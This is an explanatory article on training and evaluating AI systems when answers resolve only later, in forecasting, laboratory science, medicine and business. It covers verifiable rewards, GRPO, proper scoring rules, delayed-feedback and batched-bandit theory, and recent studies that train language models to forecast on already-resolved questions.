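# Training and testing AI where answers can be checked only later: forecasting, experimental science, medicine and business

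## What makes an answer checkable only later, and why does that matter for training AI?

Developers train many AI systems by trial and error. A model answers a question, someone or something grades the answer, and training adjusts the model so that well-graded answers become more likely. This training can go only as fast as the grading. A computer can run a new program against a set of tests in seconds, but grading a forecast of next year's inflation means waiting for the year to pass, grading a candidate drug means running a trial, and grading a company's plan to enter a new market means seeing whether the product sells. Resolution is the moment when the true answer becomes known, and feedback delay is the time between giving an answer and learning whether it was right.

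Many questions in forecasting, experimental science, medicine and business have answers that can be checked only after a long delay. The easiest way to see how this delay affects an AI system's training is to compare these questions with ones whose answers can be checked quickly.

### Training against a checker

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the reward at first came from people's opinions. People compared pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learned to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a check of each answer against a fact or a test, and named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

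The model attempts a problem, and a checking function compares the attempt with the known answer. The function gives a fixed reward for a match (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and nothing otherwise. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. *Tulu 3* used this method on roughly 30,000 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions for which a short program could check whether the model had complied.

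Quick checking allows a model to be trained on millions of graded attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

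DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier standard method trained a second model, of about the same size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward *r* with the group's average:

*advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

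Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

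Even programming can be slow to check. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in early 2025 that long evaluation times had kept them from using reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering tasks, and that their model had improved little on those tasks as a result.

### Four obstacles

Scale AI, which sells training environments, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with "limited progress in tasks with weak or delayed verification" in *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a 2026 talk. "Weak or delayed" covers at least four separate obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

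Delay is the plainest. A forecast of next year's inflation costs almost nothing to check, since the statistics office publishes the figure and anyone can read it, but no amount of money brings the figure forward. DeepSeek drew R1-Zero's attempts in rounds of 8,192, each round from the model as the earlier rounds had left it, so the whole training took about 650 rounds. If every round had to wait a month for its outcomes, 650 rounds would take 54 years, even with all the outcomes of a round arriving together. Throughput, the number of checked answers that arrive per unit of time, is a different quantity. Ten thousand forecasts can resolve on the same morning, each after a year's wait. (A trainer can also use events that have already happened and skip the wait, which brings troubles of its own.)

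The cost of checking an answer is separate from how long the check takes and from whether a right answer exists. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) gives the example of chemical synthesis. A proposed reaction pathway either produces the substance or does not, but a chemist has to run the reaction to find out. The experiment may take only a day, but it uses reagents, equipment and skilled labour, and the model gets only as many attempts as somebody will pay for. Toner makes the same point about human graders, who become scarcer and more expensive as the tasks become more specialised.

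Outcomes depend partly on luck, so they can be misleading about whether an answer was good. A patient may recover while taking a useless drug, and a model that recommended the drug would be rewarded. The recovery is real, but it is weak evidence that the advice was good. Repeating the test over many patients averages out the luck, but it multiplies the cost and requires the capacity to test many cases quickly.

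Checkers, including automatic ones, make errors of their own. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two rates: how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. If these rates are 10% and 20%, and accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap that drives learning therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.7. A trainer who knows both rates can subtract 0.1 from every reward and divide by 0.7, which restores the averages to 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues derive a correction that is unbiased in this sense, and report that it improved training under both artificial and real checker errors.

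A checker that always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer does more harm than one that makes random mistakes, because it will teach the model to produce that kind of answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and show that what a trainer observes during training is in general not enough to detect the accepted errors. They can reduce these errors by adding audits, meaning extra feedback about whether answers are really correct. Audits are hard in slow fields. A trainer can replace a late outcome, such as a patient's survival, with an early measurement, such as a tumour's shrinkage, but the early measurement is an imperfect checker, and auditing it properly means waiting for the late outcome.

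The missing counterfactual is the obstacle that waiting does not remove. A counterfactual is what would have happened if a different decision had been made, and nobody ever observes it. Suppose a model advises a retailer to open shops abroad, the retailer does so, and two years later the shops lose money. The losses don't show that the advice was wrong, because staying at home might have been worse.

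GRPO requires a reward for every answer in the group. With forecasts, one outcome is enough to grade all 16 answers, because the outcomes of real-world events are independent of the model, as *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) notes. Forecasts that affect the events they describe, such as a widely believed prediction of a bank run, are an exception. In chemistry, testing 16 proposed pathways takes 16 experiments, which is expensive but possible. The retailer can follow only one of 16 pieces of advice, so the other 15 never get a reward.

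The four fields differ a good deal in which obstacles they face. The entries below are rough, and every field contains exceptions.

| Field | Delay | Cost per check | Noise in the outcome | Missing counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Days to years, depending on the question | Low | High for any single event | Rarely a problem |
| Laboratory science | Often hours to weeks, longer for living organisms | High | Moderate; repeated runs reduce it | Small: a laboratory can test alternatives side by side |
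| Medicine | Days to many years | High | High, because patients differ | Serious: each patient follows one course of treatment |
| Business | Weeks to years | High when the test is the decision itself | High, because markets shift meanwhile | Serious, above all for large one-off decisions |

Randomised trials in medicine assign patients to treatments by chance, which reveals the average difference between the treatments but not how a particular patient would have fared on the other drug. Companies can run similar experiments by varying prices or web pages across thousands of customers, but they can hardly do this with a merger.

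Of these fields, forecasting has the fewest problems. Forecasts take little effort to check, and checking them seldom depends on an unobserved counterfactual, so the remaining problems are delay and noise. This makes forecasting the natural place to extend verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and code, and Turtel and colleagues present their work as such an extension.

### How to score a probability

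A checker for mathematics can give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Forecasts need a more finely graded reward, because a sensible forecaster gives a probability, and whether the event happens does not prove a forecast of 70% right or wrong. Rewarding every forecast on the correct side of 50% would not teach a model to distinguish 51% from 99%, because both would earn the same reward.

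Meteorologists met this problem first. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now bears his name is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

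*Brier score = (p − y)²*

A lower Brier score is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier as the first to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs.

Such a score is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

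An example shows the Brier score doing this. Let the true chance of an event be 70%. A forecaster who reports 0.7 pays 0.3² = 0.09 when the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 when it does not. Her average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who reports 0.8 pays 0.04 or 0.64, and averages 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. Reporting certainty costs 0.30. For a true chance *q* the algebra gives

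*expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²*

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when the reported probability p equals q. The term q(1 − q), here 0.21, is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster receives. If no available information could sharpen the 70% estimate, this term reflects irreducible uncertainty.

A small change to the scoring rule can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. If the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome rather than the square of that distance, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0. A model trained on that score would learn to claim certainty about anything it considered more likely than not.

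The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Turtel and colleagues use it as their training reward. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecast gives 100% to an event that fails to happen, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score. Turtel and colleagues limit their model's forecasts to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. The choice between proper rules matters because two of them can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain.

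A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts only on average. On any single event in the example, the forecaster who says 0.8 has a 70% chance of beating the honest one who says 0.7, because the event usually happens and 0.8 is closer when it does. The honest forecaster's average advantage is 0.01 per question, while the gap between their scores varies randomly by about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. This noise is tolerable over thousands of resolved questions, but twenty are far too few to reliably tell the two forecasters apart.

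Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores also depend on how predictable the questions are. On events with a true chance of 95%, a forecaster who says 75% gets an average Brier score of about 0.09, far better than the 0.21 a perfect forecaster gets on events with a true chance of 70%. A Brier score therefore means little without knowing the questions, and two forecasters can be compared only on the same set.

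### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made the link between checking and training into a general claim. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task rises in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable:

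- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions to one problem can be ranked by how good they are.

Wei lists speed and simultaneous checking separately, which matches the distinction between feedback delay and throughput. An inflation forecast fails on speed, and also on noise if it is the only forecast scored, but it does well on the other three criteria. Wei's example of a task that fails is a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years.

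Wei's reason is that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps with a strong signal in each. He thinks this speed of iteration explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. That is plausible, but the "law" is better read as a conjecture. Calling the relationship "proportional" would require a scale of verifiability, and Wei offers none. His main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, so they can hardly show that AI does worse on them.

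Two considerations make the law less discouraging for slow fields, even if it is broadly right. First, Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to verify. A mathematics problem, for example, is trivial to grade once someone has written the answer key. Questions about past events can be graded in the same way because their outcomes are already known. Second, training on automatically graded problems may improve a model at other tasks. Toner asks how far this spillover extends. She guessed in 2025 that automatic grading would reach only a small share of the tasks people care about, but that spillover would let small, hand-made datasets cover much of the rest. For example, models seem to have learned from mathematics and code to notice mistakes and backtrack, which could also help with medical questions.

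We can't tell from either consideration how much a given delay harms training. Wei sets the threshold at a few seconds but does not say how much worse training becomes when the check takes an hour, a month or a year.

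## How much does a late answer slow learning in theory?

Mathematicians have studied late answers for decades, motivated by problems in clinical trials, web advertising and computer memory. Their results are more exact than Wei's threshold of a few seconds. Broadly, a long wait does limited harm if the learner has to wait only a few times, but it slows learning greatly if every attempt must build on the previous result.

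### Delay and throughput

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 new forecasting questions every day, and each question resolves after 90 days. No answers arrive for the first 90 days, and then 1,000 arrive every day. By the end of the first year, the questions from the first 275 days have resolved, so the developer has 275,000 checked answers instead of the 365,000 it would have had without the delay. In the second year it receives 365,000, the same number as it would without the delay.

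Now suppose that the developer wants to see how the model did on one set of questions before choosing the next. Each set is then a dependent round, meaning a round of trials that the developer can't design until the previous round's results arrive. The first round starts on day 0 and its results arrive on day 90, when the second round can start. The fourth round's results arrive on day 360, so only about four dependent rounds fit into the year, even if each round has ten times as many questions.

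The general bound follows directly. If each round takes at least *D* days to resolve, then each round starts at least *D* days after the one before, and *R* rounds need

*elapsed time ≥ R × D*

Throughput sets a second limit. Collecting *N* answers at *λ* per day takes about *D + N/λ* days, and the project takes at least as long as the larger of the two limits. A developer who needs 100,000 answers in four rounds has a throughput limit of 190 days and a round limit of 360 days. Using two rounds instead of four would shorten this project, but asking more questions per day would not.

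No learning method can beat the round limit, because the limit depends only on the definition of a dependent round. Most of the theory below is about how many dependent rounds a task requires, which the limit does not determine.

Training can continue during the wait. In the example, the developer can update the model every day with that morning's answers. But those answers are for forecasts the model made 90 days earlier, before its last 90 updates. The training therefore amounts to about 90 chains of updates running in parallel, each advancing four times a year.

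### Delay can multiply losses or only add to them

Theorists usually measure the cost of learning by regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned:

*regret after n decisions = total reward of the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight − total reward of the learner*

If one drug cures 70% of patients and another 50%, a doctor who gives the worse drug to 30 patients before settling on the better one has an expected regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6 cures. When answers arrive without delay, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee in many problems grows as the square root of the number of decisions, *n*, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

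Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, analysed delay in the adversarial setting, where the learner's guarantee must hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chose to make it predict badly. Suppose the learner makes one prediction a day and each answer arrives 90 days later. The best worst-case strategy is to rotate among 91 separate predictors. The first predicts on days 1, 92 and 183, the second on days 2, 93 and 184, and so on. Each predictor gets its answer before its next turn, so it faces no delay, but it learns from only one day in 91.

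If a single predictor without delay has a regret of at most *f(n)*, and *m* is the number of answers outstanding at any time (here 90), the rota has a regret of at most

*(m + 1) × f(n / (m + 1))*

When *f* is the square root, this comes to √((m + 1)n), or about 9.5 times the regret without delay. The learner needs 91 times as many predictions to reduce its average regret to a given level.

The 91 predictors ignore each other's data, but sharing it would not help against an opponent who holds the pattern of outcomes steady for 91 days and then changes it. The first answer from each 91-day block arrives only after the block is over, so the whole block amounts to a single decision with 91 times the stakes.

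A much milder result holds when the outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same, which theorists call the stochastic setting. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that delay then only adds to regret. Their method keeps a queue of results for each option and feeds them to an ordinary learning algorithm as though they had just happened. If the algorithm asks for an option whose queue is empty, the learner goes on choosing that option until a result comes in. This works because a cure from last spring is as informative about a drug as a cure from this morning. The bound is

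*regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most results outstanding)*

where an option's gap is the average reward lost by choosing it instead of the best one. For the two drugs above, with at most 90 patients awaiting results, the extra regret is at most 0.2 × 90 = 18 cures, whether the doctor treats a thousand patients or a million.

Both bounds measure delay by the number of outstanding answers, which grows with the number of questions asked per day. With 1,000 questions a day and a 90-day delay, about 90,000 answers are outstanding. In the adversarial formula with square-root regret, the average regret after *t* days is then about √(90,000 / (1,000*t*)) = √(90/*t*). The 1,000 cancels out, so in the worst case average regret depends only on how many 90-day periods have passed, and asking more questions a day doesn't reduce it. In the stochastic setting, extra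 questions still help, and the penalty for the delay fades as the number of decisions grows.

Real problems fall between the two settings. A molecule will bind to a protein just as strongly next year, but competitors respond to a price cut. Delay can also slow learning considerably when new options appear, even if nothing else changes. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) describes an e-book marketplace where the outcome of a purchase is unknown for 90 days and new books arrive every day. To the extent that each book needs its own results, the additive penalty applies again to each new title.

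Joulani and colleagues believe the contrast between multiplying and adding holds in general, but they have matching lower bounds only for problems in which each answer reveals how every alternative would have done. Forecasting is such a problem, since one outcome is enough to score every possible forecast. Where the learner sees only the result of its own choice, it can use the waiting time to try different options, so the argument from blocks of identical days no longer works.

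Delays also vary, but a few very late answers are fairly harmless. If the delays are random with a finite average, the expected maximum number of outstanding answers exceeds that average only by terms that grow slowly with *n*. For delays with no upper limit, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) proves that its learner converges in the long run, though this may be too late to be useful when there is a deadline.

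Regret is the right measure for a doctor, whose early mistakes harm patients. It matters less to a developer training a forecaster, because bad practice forecasts hurt nobody. Late answers mainly delay the developer, who therefore needs to know how many rounds of training must wait for answers from the round before.

### A few rounds can be enough

In clinical trials, doctors treat patients in groups and wait for one group's results before planning the next group's treatment. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked how much worse this works than learning from each patient in turn. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and a bandit problem is the choice between several machines, or treatments, whose average payouts are unknown.

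In their scheme the doctors split every batch except the last equally between two treatments. If one treatment is ahead by more than chance would explain, all later patients get it. If there is still no clear winner when the last batch begins, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the better average so far. With well-chosen batch sizes, the worst-case regret for *T* patients in *M* batches grows roughly as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)):

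| Number of batches | Regret grows as | Value for a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| A new decision after every patient | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its values are useful only for comparing rows. The value for four batches is close to the value for a million separate decisions.

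So few rounds can do so well because of how the batches are sized. With three batches and a million patients, the first batch ends after about 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000. The first batch is large enough to detect a large difference between the treatments. A difference too small to detect there does little harm per patient, so the doctors can make the second batch far larger. The sizes are set so that no batch does much more total harm than the others.

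*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of treatments. The number of batches needed to match the best worst-case regret, to within logarithmic factors, grows as log log *T*. Going from a million patients to a billion raises log log *T* only from 4.3 to 4.9, with logarithms to base 2. The paper also found that adjusting the batch sizes as results come in is essentially no better than fixing them beforehand. Meeting a stricter standard takes more batches. When one treatment is clearly the best, the regret of a doctor who learns from every patient grows only as log *T*. Matching that takes about log *T* batches, and log *T* is about 20 for a million patients.

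At 90 days per batch, then, a year can be enough to choose well between known options.

### More rounds when each step opens up the next

The bandit results assume that the options are fixed in advance, as they are when comparing two existing drugs. Drug design often violates this assumption, because a chemist thinks of the third version of a molecule after seeing how the second one failed.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks made up of *H* successive steps, where each choice affects the situation at the next step. The learner deploys a strategy and can change it only after collecting a large batch of attempts with it. Huang and colleagues proved that for the hardest such tasks, the number of deployments must grow roughly in proportion to *H*, however the learner explores. If each deployment has to use a single strategy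 with no randomness, the number grows as *d × H*, where *d* is the number of features that describe a situation and a choice.

A learner gets information only about the situations it reaches. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment with several stages. If the treatment fails at one stage, patients may drop out, leaving too few for the doctors to learn what works at the next. Each deployment extends what the learner knows by only a few steps.

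Higher throughput can reduce the number of rounds needed, as a simplified case shows. Take a treatment with 30 stages and 10 options at each, only one of which allows the patient to go on. If doctors choose at random for a million patients, about one patient gets through six stages, and doctors learn the right option for each of the six from that patient's record. The next million patients start with those six choices, and about one gets six stages further, so the whole treatment takes five rounds to learn. With only 100 patients per round, doctors learn about two stages each time and need 15 rounds. At 90 days per round, five rounds take 15 months and 15 rounds take nearly four years. But the number of patients needed grows exponentially. Learning one more stage per round takes ten times as many patients, and finishing in a single round would take about 10³⁰. Huang and colleagues rule out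 such solutions by requiring batches of a practical size.

Their bound is for the worst case. They note that the number of deployments can fall if the learner can start from a wide range of situations, or reach all of them within a few steps. For instance, a chemist who can buy an intermediate compound can test the fifth reaction of a synthesis before the fourth one works.

Nobody has established where language-model training falls between these extremes. DeepSeek's developers chose to train R1-Zero for about 650 rounds, but rounds in their field are quick, so they had little reason to use fewer. The bandit results suggest that a developer who had to wait a month for each round could perhaps manage with far fewer, larger ones. But if the model has to master one skill before it can attempt the next, Huang and colleagues' bound is the better guide, and larger batches will not help much.

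### When one result has to grade many steps

A late result often reflects many decisions. A patient recovers after a course of treatment, or a product fails after hundreds of choices about design, price and advertising. Working out which of the choices helped or hurt is called credit assignment. The problem can arise without delay, as in a quick chess game scored only at the end, but it hinders learning most in slow fields because they have few results to learn from.

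*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares learners that see a reward after each of *H* steps with learners that see only the total at the end. In a broad class of tasks, those with low "coverability", the number of attempts guaranteed to be enough for learning is only about *H* times larger when learners see just the total. For a ten-step treatment, this means up to roughly ten times as many patients. Coverability is a measure of how well one fixed mix of situations and choices can represent everything that any strategy might run into.

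To get this guarantee, their algorithm estimates the reward of each step and the value of each situation together, favouring the most optimistic combination that still fits the results so far. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of estimating the step rewards first and then planning with them can fail completely, because a wrong estimate can steer the learner away from the attempts that would correct it.

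In other tasks, a learner that sees only the total needs far more attempts. Chen and colleagues constructed a task with just two steps, in which the learner knows in advance how its choices lead from one situation to another. If it sees a reward after each step, it needs on the order of *d²/ε²* attempts to get within *ε* of the best strategy, where *d* is again a number of features. If it sees only the total, the number of attempts grows exponentially with *d*. For *d* = 30 and *ε* = 0.1, with all the unknown constants set to 1, this is 90,000 attempts against about 10 trillion. Without the clues in the separate rewards, the learner has to search for one good direction among exponentially many, and almost every attempt earns the same total.

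This gives trainers a reason to record intermediate results even when they can wait for the final outcome. For example, a blood test halfway through a treatment can help show which half of the treatment worked.

### One bit per month

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord quantifies how little information an end result provides, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

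Language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Ord estimates that each token gives the model at most 16 bits to learn from at the start of this training and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit, and only after the model has written its whole answer. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a reasoning problem of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 for a software task of a million tokens, which is 3 million times less than the 3 bits from ordinary text.

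A pass-or-fail grade carries one bit of information only if the model passes half the time. If it passes 95% of the time, the grade carries 0.29 bits on average, because a pass was already likely. Luck in the outcome reduces the information further.

Ord's figures measure how much a model learns per unit of computation and don't account for time. A 10,000-token forecast yields at most one bit whether it resolves tomorrow or next year, and a mathematics problem of the same length also yields at most one bit. The programmer Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, does consider time. If a model is to learn to manage month-long projects, Newman writes, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

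This is true of a single project, or of a chain in which each project depends on the result of the last, but not of projects that run side by side. Running 10,000 projects at once would yield up to 10,000 bits a month. That many real projects would be very expensive, but posing that many forecasting questions is cheap. The 275,000 answers in the example at the start of this section carry at most 275,000 bits, if each is a yes or a no. By Ord's estimate, a model could get that much from about 92,000 tokens of ordinary text, roughly the length of a novel. Sampling 16 forecasts for each question would not raise the total, because all 16 would be graded against the same outcome.

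A model can improve a lot from small amounts of information, even the novel's worth that a year of forecasting provides. If each grade in R1-Zero's training was a simple pass or fail, its 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, and the model still became far better at competition mathematics. One explanation is that the model had already learned most of what it needed from text, so the grades were needed only to select among things it could already do. In the ideal case, 20 bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a million.

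Ord warns against reading too much into the ratio. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may fall well short of them in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, unlike much of the text on the internet. A grade that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

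To reconcile his figures with the success of reinforcement learning, Ord hypothesises that it makes models much better at the tasks they are trained on but only a little better at others. If he is right, training on mathematics and code will help models in other subjects less than Toner hoped, and fields where answers come late will need more checked answers of their own.

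## How can a model be trained on forecasts without waiting for events?

Trainers avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff is June 2024 and the training takes place in January 2026, the trainer can ask who will become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025 and grade the answer at once. A question like this, whose outcome is known to the trainer but missing from the model's earlier training text, is called a resolved question.

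Training on questions that have already been resolved removes the delay and the limit it puts on the number of training rounds, because every outcome is known before training begins. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 110,000 questions in roughly three days, using one machine with eight graphics processors. A known outcome can be used to grade any forecast of that event, whereas old records of experiments or business decisions contain results only for the options that somebody tried.

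### From old news to a training step

The trainer first needs an archive of text with reliable dates. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used monthly snapshots of news sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They avoided online search engines, which can return pages edited after their stated date.

Some trainers take their questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. Markets offer a limited supply, so other trainers have language models write the questions. Chandak and colleagues gave one model 248,321 news articles and asked it for three questions about each, with answers taken word for word from the article. A second model threw out questions that the article did not clearly answer, kept the best one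 per article, and rewrote those that gave the answer away, as over 40% did. After further filters, 52,183 of the 744,963 questions remained. This training set, OpenForesight, cost about $2,200 to make, or four cents a question. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions forecast better than one trained on 30,000 that had gone through only the check for giveaways, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse than it had been before.

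In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used software to write each question from news published before a chosen date, rather than from reports of the outcome. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then searched later news to find out what had happened. Questions written beforehand can have dull answers, such as a strike that never took place, whereas those drawn from reports of the outcome always concern something that editors thought worth printing.

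The trainer then hides everything dated after the forecast. *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe from Thinking Machines, a company that sells model training as a service, includes a prompt that asks for the probability that Real Madrid will beat Paris Saint-Germain in a football match on 9 July 2025. The prompt gives the model short summaries of articles about the teams and players, as they stood the day before, but not the market price. If later information reaches the model, a problem known as temporal leakage, the model would be able to score well without forecasting.

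In the recipe, the model reasons about each question 32 times and gives a probability each time. The reward for each forecast is one minus its Brier score. Real Madrid did not win, so four forecasts giving it a 20%, 40%, 50% and 70% chance would receive rewards of 0.96, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.51. Most forecasting studies use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.765, from each reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. The resulting advantages are +0.195, +0.075, −0.015 and −0.255. Training then makes the reasoning behind the 20% and 40% forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely.

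A forecast of 0% would have scored best on this question alone. The model learns to forecast 20% only because it is trained on many events that look about as likely as this one, and about a fifth of them happen.

### Four studies

In a 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 machine-written questions. They tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions whose forecast dates all fell after the last training outcome. The best version, which combined seven forecasts for each question, had an average Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1, and 0.151 for the market price.

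Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. The trained model's lead over o1 is statistically significant but small, and Turtel and colleagues don't mention averaging o1's forecasts. The extra data seems to have added little. The version trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199, and using eleven times as many questions and averaging the forecasts improved that by only 0.009 in total.

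Training also reduced the model's calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.089 to 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events that she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Turtel and colleagues also simulated a bet of one share on every test question, adding a cent to each price for costs. The model made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433, almost all of it on questions that the market put between 40% and 60%. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit if its forecasts contain some information that the price lacks.

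*Future-as-Label* reports a larger gain from fewer questions. Turtel and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. Each of the 160 training steps used 32 questions, with four forecasts per question. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family, seven times larger but without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

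The gain was large partly because the untrained model was weak. It scored hardly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Much of its error came from poor calibration, which is easier to correct than poor knowledge. If the calibration gap were the same size at every probability, the amount by which training reduced it would account for about half of the improvement.

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on OpenForesight and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Most OpenForesight questions ask for a name or a place. For example, the model may have to name the new prime minister and give the probability that the name is right. Another model then checks whether the name matches the true answer. Chandak and colleagues prefer these questions because, on yes-or-no questions, a model that reasons badly is still rewarded about half the time by luck. On 302 test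 questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times larger, although several larger models named the right answer more often.

Training on one kind of question, open-ended or yes-or-no, does little to improve forecasts on the other. In a comparison with 20,000 training questions of either kind, training on open-ended questions raised accuracy on other open-ended questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, while training on yes-or-no questions hardly improved the Brier score on open-ended questions. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts.

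Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) is a guest post by Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 machine-written questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?". Research agents had already collected background on each question. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and assigns each a weight, and a tool combines them into one probability. Training raised the model's average Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On this logarithmic scale, answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities given to what actually happened from 65% to 69%.

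The improvement is substantial, but the lead over Gemini is weak evidence. The Metaculus tournament had only 113 yes-or-no questions, according to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which also uses the tournament to test a gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting. Those questions resolved between May and July 2025, while Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, so the model may have learned something in training about how 2025 turned out. The other three studies tested only on forecasts dated after those used in training.

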